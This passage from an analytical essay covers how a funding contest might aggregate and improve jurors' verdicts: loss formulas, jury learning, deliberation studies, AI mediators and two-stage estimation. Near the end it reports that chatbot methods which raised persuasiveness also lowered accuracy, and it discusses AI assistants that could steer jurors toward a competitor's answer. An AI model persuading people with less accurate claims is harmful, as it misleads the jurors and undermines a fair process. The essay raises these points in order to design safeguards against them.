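The extreme answer moves A's share by 14 points under squared error and by less than 3 under Huber loss. It has no effect under absolute error or the choices-only formula, but both discard other information. Absolute error returns the median, which doesn't reflect the two jurors' preference for B. The choices-only formula ignores the multipliers and gives A four times B's money, although no juror in the first case gave a multiplier above 2.

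The choice of formula affects A's share more here than the extreme juror does. When all ten jurors give ordinary answers, A's share ranges from 60% to 80% depending on the formula. This supports Gasquez's complaint about the formula's effect on payments. Huber loss did not prevent the 30% weight he criticises in the pilot, more than 13 times an equal share among 45 projects. It limits the effect of a single odd verdict, but not the weight of a project that many jurors rate highly or that too few comparisons link to the others.

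Gasquez wants a clearer process for deciding who chooses the formula and why. So far the organisers have used squared error for the 2025 competition, absolute differences for the GG24 dependencies and, according to an entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Huber loss for that contest's 98 main projects. There may be good reasons for each choice, but an organiser could avoid suspicion by announcing the formula before seeing any verdicts, then publishing the shares that the other formulas would have produced.

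Gasquez also suggests fixing the shares in advance according to Zipf's law, under which the second project gets half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. Jurors and competitors would only have to rank the projects. With 98 projects, the first would receive 19.4% and the last 0.2%. No juror could inflate a share with a large multiplier, but the jury could no longer give the top two projects equal shares. In a pool of $350,000, swapping first and second place would move about $34,000 from one project to the other.

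### Modelling the jurors on purpose

Contest organisers try to stop competitors from learning who the jurors are, whereas Gordon, Patel and colleagues made learning this the goal in *Jury Learning* (2022). They worked on detecting toxic comments, where raters often disagree and developers usually train a model on the majority's answer. They wanted developers to choose openly whose answers should count.

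They used a public dataset of 107,620 comments, with five raters per comment and 17,280 raters in all. Each rater had scored at least 20 comments from 0 to 4 and had given details such as gender, race and political affiliation. When the researchers reduced the scores to toxic or not, raters disagreed 35.9% of the time. Their system works in four steps:

1. A model learns to predict each rater's score for a new comment from the text, the rater's groups and the rater's own past answers. The design borrows from the software that recommends films.
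2. The user fills 12 seats by describing the jurors, for example six women and six men.
3. The system repeatedly draws raters who fit the description, predicts their scores and averages them for each jury.
4. The median of those juries' averages becomes the verdict.

The system can also search for the smallest change in the jury's membership that would reverse the verdict, which shows how much the outcome depends on who the jurors are.

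The model's average error in predicting one rater's score was 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for everybody. A version that knew the raters' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individual raters. In predicting the average score of ten raters, the model had an error of 0.27 and the standard model 0.41. Sixteen online moderators then designed juries with 2.9 times as many non-White members as the training data implied, and these juries changed 14% of the classifications.

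For Deep Funding, this approach would separate predicting verdicts from deciding whose verdicts matter. Suppose founders say the wallet is worth 4 times the library, and researchers say the library is worth 4 times the wallet. If the verdicts are combined by averaging their logarithms, a jury of nine founders and three researchers values the wallet at 2 times the library, and a jury of six and six values them equally. Competitors could earn money for predicting both groups accurately, while the community publicly chose how many seats each group gets.

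If founders and researchers both overrate famous projects by a factor of 2, every combination of seats will also double the estimate of the wallet's value. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that taking the median across juries protects against errors about a few jurors, but works less well against errors that affect most of them. The method also needs personal information that secrecy is meant to protect, and far more data than Deep Funding has. In the early round on Ethereum's direct dependencies, 30 jurors gave an average of 13 verdicts each.

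#### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later systems need less computing or less data per person. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compared a new model with jury learning and found that the new model was about as accurate or better across the datasets and trained roughly twice as fast. Other researchers have applied the idea to the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) surveys methods that fit a separate reward model to each rater or to each group of raters with similar backgrounds or inferred preferences.

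Freedman represents each person as a short list of weights on a few scoring functions that everyone shares. Developers learn the functions once from a large dataset, so adding a juror requires estimating only that juror's weights. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons per person were enough. GG24 jurors are asked for about that many, but Deep Funding has no large dataset for learning the functions.

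The jurors' models then rank a set of answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. In a demonstration with simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, the fitted models matched the simulated people's ordering of pairs of answers 86% to 91% of the time. Four voting rules picked the same answer in seven of nine cases when the jurors came from a single century, and in one of three when the jury mixed centuries. The choice of voting rule may therefore matter more when a jury is diverse. Freedman wrote the simulated people's values by hand, so the demonstration shows how the system behaves but not whether it would represent real people well.

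*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether raters have stable preferences before fitting a model to each one. For a jury, they can do this by asking each juror the same question more than once. In the 10% project example, lasting differences between jurors account for a variance of 9 and noise for 16, so even a perfect model of every juror could explain only 36% of the variation between their verdicts on that project.

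## Deliberation and second judgments

If every juror makes the same error, changing who sits on the panel or how the organisers combine the verdicts won't remove it. The organisers have to change how jurors reach their judgments, by giving them more time, more information or a chance to hear one another's reasons. Researchers have tried all three. Groups moved closer to the truth in some experiments and became more extreme in others, and most of the experiments used questions quite unlike Deep Funding's.

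### Thinking for longer

The designers of Deep Funding disagreed about how long a juror should spend on a pair, suggesting anything from five seconds to ten minutes. A volunteer writing as kronosapiens analysed the 611 early verdicts and compared the time jurors took with the answers they gave. For the projects that Ethereum depends on directly, time and multiplier were unrelated. When two jurors had judged the same pair, the slower one rarely gave a very different answer, and any large differences seemed random. Among the more varied dependencies of those projects, the slower juror typically gave a smaller multiplier but seldom chose the other project. Kronosapiens concludes that organisers should ask for more and faster verdicts.

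Nobody timed the jurors, so the analysis treats the gap between one vote and the next as thinking time, even though it could include interruptions such as phone calls. The gap also includes typing. Its correlation with the length of the juror's written reasons was 0.41 in one set of verdicts and 0.19 in the other. The analysis compares different people, so it can't show what any of them would have said with more time. If two jurors know the wallet but have never heard of the library, looking at the two names for ten minutes won't tell them how many projects use the library.

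A larger experiment also found little benefit from a second attempt. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires eight questions with known answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People had 20 seconds for each question and later answered all eight again. On the four questions that nobody had discussed in between, averaging the second answers instead of the first reduced the error by less than 3%.

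### Discussing in small groups

For the other four questions, people formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer. The average of four groups' answers had 49.2% less error than the average of 1,400 individual first answers. One or two groups did no better than the same number of people answering separately, so the gain came from combining several discussions.

The agreed answers were also less biased than the average of the members' first answers, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.03). Discussion may therefore reduce a shared bias. None of seven simple rules, such as following the most confident member, reproduced the groups' accuracy. When Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 students, the students said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together. In *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Stafford points to a 2025 follow-up whose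 title credits "collective problem decomposition", meaning breaking a question into parts.

Discussion made the members of each group more alike and the groups more different from one another. As a result, revised answers from people in different groups had 26% less error, on average, than the same number of answers from people in the same group. An organiser with 25 jurors should therefore run five separate discussions instead of one.

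Showing people each other's numbers without discussion does much less. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, five times each. Between rounds, the students saw either nothing, the average estimate of their group of 12, or every estimate in the group. Seeing other people's estimates narrowed the range of answers without significantly reducing the group's error, and it made the students more confident.

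Those students shared a bias from the start. The geometric mean of their first estimates was too low on all six questions, by 12% to 55%. For the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, it was 338 kilometres, when the true figure is 734. As the estimates converged, the true value came to lie nearer the edge of their range. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the same danger. People who learn what a biased crowd thinks move towards its most common answers, and the crowd then appears to agree on something false. A jury interface that displayed other jurors' verdicts or the market's prices could have the same effect.

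The case for keeping people independent isn't settled. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that influence reliably improves a group's estimates if no member has much more of it than the others. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and concluded that the effect depends on how the first estimates are distributed. When a few wild guesses distort the average, giving some people more influence tends to help, because those people are unlikely to be the wild guessers. Equal influence works better when the estimates are spread evenly around a centre.

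In Deep Funding, the Huber fit already limits the effect of wild multipliers, so a dominant voice would probably add little.

### Opinions and damage awards

Jurors dividing credit have to decide what deserves it, which isn't a purely factual question like the height of the Eiffel Tower. Deliberative polling, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, deals with questions that involve values. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing papers, and let them discuss the issues in small moderated groups and question experts. Each person then answers the survey again in private. In a series of these polls for Texas electricity companies in the late 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%.

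*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes an event where more than 500 American voters met for a long weekend to discuss five national issues. Republicans and Democrats who attended moved closer together on policy than those in a control group, who answered the same questions without attending.

These polls show that informed discussion can change people's minds a great deal. It is harder to say whether the new answers are better. The Texas customers may have learned what wind power costs, or they may have picked up the enthusiasm of whoever wrote the briefing. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, including Fishkin, 2022) examined 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue across 21 deliberative polls. Groups did not routinely become uniform, move to extremes or follow their most advantaged members. This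 is reassuring about the influence of forceful group members, but not about a slant in the briefing papers that every group reads.

Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries drawn from over 3,000 citizens. Jurors first judged a case privately, then met in groups of six to agree on punitive damages, the money a court adds to punish a defendant. The juries' awards were systematically higher than their median member's private figure, and in 27% of juries the award was at least as high as the highest private figure of any member. When juries rated how severe the punishment should be instead of naming a sum, discussion raised the high ratings and lowered the low ones.

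Sunstein and colleagues attribute the rise in dollar awards after discussion to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. Discussion also made the awards more erratic. *Punitive Damages*, a book based on experiments with more than 600 mock juries, adds that jurors largely agreed in their moral judgments of the defendant but were influenced by the sum the plaintiff requested. A default value on a juror's screen could have the same effect.

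A multiplier resembles a dollar award because jurors who agree that one project is better can still choose a multiplier of 3 or 300. The tool that collected the early Deep Funding verdicts accepted any multiplier up to 1,024. Discussion could therefore raise multipliers even if jurors learned nothing about the software.

The mock juries had to agree on a single verdict, while participants in deliberative polls answer privately. The jurors had also all seen the same case, so they had few new facts to share. These differences may explain why discussion pushed the juries to extremes but not the poll participants, although the experiments did not vary them one at a time. Navajas and colleagues' results also support private answers, since on average people's revised individual estimates were more accurate than the answers their groups had agreed on. A cautious organiser would have jurors discuss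 the facts and the reasons without naming any numbers, then write down their own answers.

### Live sessions with maintainers

The closest thing to deliberation in Deep Funding so far is the two-person sessions in which Mehta walked through the interface with a maintainer. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Niemerg reports that these sessions produced the best data. Niemerg found that maintainers needed coaching on the interface and a chance to talk through their reasoning, and that an interactive brainstorming session worked better than just giving them the tool.

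This is his impression of quality, not a measurement, and several things changed at once: the participants knew their software unusually well, they worked from a table that AI had already filled in, and the person helping them ran the programme. To find out how much the host matters, organisers could assign maintainers at random to Mehta or to someone with no role in the contest, and compare how far each group's answers move from the default values.

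Niemerg's instructions to his AI model could also serve as an agenda for such a conversation. The model considered five things:

- how much of the project relies on the dependency
- what would break without it
- how hard it would be to replace
- how much work the project's developers would otherwise have had to do
- how much of the job the dependency does, compared with the project's own code

For the wallet and the library, these questions would bring up the facts that led the juror to lower her multiplier from 20 to 4. But a panel that follows the AI's agenda is more likely to reach the AI's conclusions. Jurors should be free to add their own considerations, such as whether a project brings in new users.

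### Language models as mediators

Live discussions are expensive, so researchers have tried using language models to run them. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It works in four steps:

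1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule uses those predictions to pick one.
3. The members write criticisms of the chosen statement.
4. The system drafts revised statements, and the members choose between them.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

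A jury could use such a system to summarise its disagreements, but jurors can agree on a statement without having thought it through. The system looks for statements people will endorse and does not check facts. If no juror has heard of the signing library's other users, the system will not bring them up. The second model is also a reward model, so selecting harder for high scores from it risks overoptimization.

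Recruitment could also suffer. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, report that people in Germany were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it. Deep Funding already has trouble finding jurors.

An assistant that talks to jurors one at a time could supply the missing facts, and it could also persuade them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their theory with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Persuasion brought these people closer to the evidence. But in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in experiments with almost 77,000 people that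 the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

In a contest, a persuasive assistant may supply the verdict used to score competitors. Deep Funding has already come close to this, since GG24 jurors saw recommendations based on the weights of Gasquez, a competitor in the trial.

Which competitors benefit depends on how far an assistant moves the panel. Suppose a panel would give a project 10% on its own, and its assistant argues for 14%. If the assistant moves the panel halfway, to 12%, a competitor who copied the assistant does exactly as well as one who submitted 10%. If the assistant moves the panel any further, the competitor who copied it does better.

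An organiser can measure this influence by randomly assigning each panel an assistant that argues for the wallet or one that argues for the library. If panels with the pro-wallet assistant value the wallet at 12 times the library and the other panels value it at 3 times, the assistant's side alone accounts for a factor of 4. These test panels should not decide any payments. For the panels that do, the assistant could be limited to looking up facts and showing their sources, without naming a winner or a multiplier. No competitor should supply the assistant.

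### Settling on deliberated verdicts

Full deliberation takes too long to use on every question. The procedure described earlier takes three jurors an hour and a half each, or 4.5 hours of jurors' time per question, so 200 questions would take 900 hours. At the early jurors' median of 2.8 minutes, 200 quick verdicts would take about nine hours.

An organiser can combine the two in stages:

1. Draw 200 questions at random and collect a quick verdict on each, with no default value or AI recommendation on the screen.
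2. After competitors have submitted their values or stopped trading, draw 25 of the 200 at random.
3. Have deliberating panels judge those 25, without showing them the quick verdicts.
4. Subtract the quick verdict from the deliberated one for each question, and average the 25 differences. This is the average correction.
5. Add the correction to the average of all 200 quick verdicts.
6. Pay competitors according to the 25 deliberated verdicts only.

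Originality scores make a good example because each is a single percentage. Budget shares would not work for step 5 because they always sum to one, so their average can't change. Suppose projects keep an average of 68% of their credit under the quick verdicts, and deliberation lowers the 25 scores by an average of 4 points, perhaps because jurors learn how much the projects borrow from others. If the differences have a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error of the correction is 6/√25, or 1.2 points. The corrected average is 64%, and the true correction plausibly lies between about 1.5 and 6.5 points.

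The standard error of 1.2 assumes that the 25 differences are independent. If five panels judge five questions each, and differences from the same panel have a correlation of 0.25, the variance doubles and the standard error becomes 1.7.

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for researchers who have many AI predictions and few real measurements. Here, the quick verdicts take the place of the predictions. Their shared bias doesn't distort the final estimate, because the correction removes the average gap between quick and deliberated verdicts. The 25 questions must be a random sample. If the organiser picks those where jurors disagree most, the correction will measure the gap on difficult questions instead of typical ones.

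The quick verdicts still add a lot of precision. Suppose deliberated scores vary from project to project with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average of 25 deliberated verdicts alone would have a standard error of 20/√25, or 4. For the two-stage estimate, the variance is

20²/200 + 6² × (1/25 − 1/200) = 3.26

Some of the error comes from sampling only 200 projects, and some from deliberating on only 25 of them. The standard error is 1.8. Matching that without the quick verdicts would take about 123 deliberated ones.

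The correction removes the average error, but scores for individual projects can still be wrong. If quick jurors overrate famous projects by 8 points and judge obscure ones correctly, subtracting 4 points from everything leaves the famous projects 4 points too high and the obscure ones 4 points too low. Estimating a separate correction for each group would fix this, but with 12 or 13 questions per group, each correction has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

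### What competitors would predict instead

Once deliberated verdicts decide the payments, competitors should submit the verdict they expect a deliberating panel to reach, using the quick verdicts only to help predict it. If earlier rounds show that deliberation usually lowers the scores of famous projects, competitors should lower their estimates for those projects too.

In the earlier example, a project deserves 10% but gets an expected quick verdict of 14%. The table shows what happens if deliberation removes 3 of the 4 points of shared bias. It covers the three competitors from the earlier comparison and a fourth who has studied deliberating panels, and it leaves out the panel's own variation.

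| Competitor | Aims at | Typical error | Expected loss, quick verdicts (14%) | Expected loss, deliberated verdicts (11%) | Expected squared distance from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% | 5 points | 41 | 26 | 25 |
| Software expert | 10% | 2 points | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Jury expert | 14% | 1 point | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| Deliberation expert | 11% | 1 point | 10 | 1 | 2 |

The jury expert wins if quick verdicts settle the contest, but loses to the software expert if deliberated ones do. An organiser should therefore avoid using quick verdicts to choose finalists, because that could eliminate the software expert before the deliberated verdicts count.

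With only 25 deliberated verdicts, luck can also decide a close contest. The organiser can reduce its influence by applying the two-stage method to the scores. This means taking each competitor's average loss on all 200 quick verdicts, then adding the average of deliberated loss minus quick loss on the 25 questions. On average, the result equals the loss the competitor would have had if panels had deliberated on every question. The method reduces luck only if quick and deliberated losses tend to rise and fall together. Otherwise the organiser would do better to use the 25 deliberated verdicts alone, or to combine deliberated verdicts from several rounds before paying a large prize.

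Competitors will learn the biases of the deliberating panels too. The deliberation expert in the table aims at 11% rather than 10%, and each round of published verdicts makes that easier. A competitor might learn that panels trust whatever the briefing file puts first, or that one facilitator always steers discussion towards security.

The harm this does depends on how much bias remains after deliberation. In a pool of $350,000, the remaining percentage point of bias gives the project an extra $3,500, compared with $14,000 for the original four points. But if discussion raised the expected verdict to 16%, as it did in the mock juries, the project would receive an extra $21,000, and the organisers would have done better to keep the quick verdicts.

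Rotating the files and facilitators, as well as the jurors, turns some of these biases into variation that competitors can't predict.

Organisers can get some warning of a bad procedure by including questions of fact. Before and after each discussion, jurors could estimate, without looking it up, how many of the contest's projects use the library. The organisers can count the real number, which for blst was 26. If the estimates move towards the real count while the multipliers change, jurors are probably revising their verdicts because they have learned something. If the multipliers change but the estimates don't improve, the organisers should find out what else moved the jurors before using those verdicts to decide payments.
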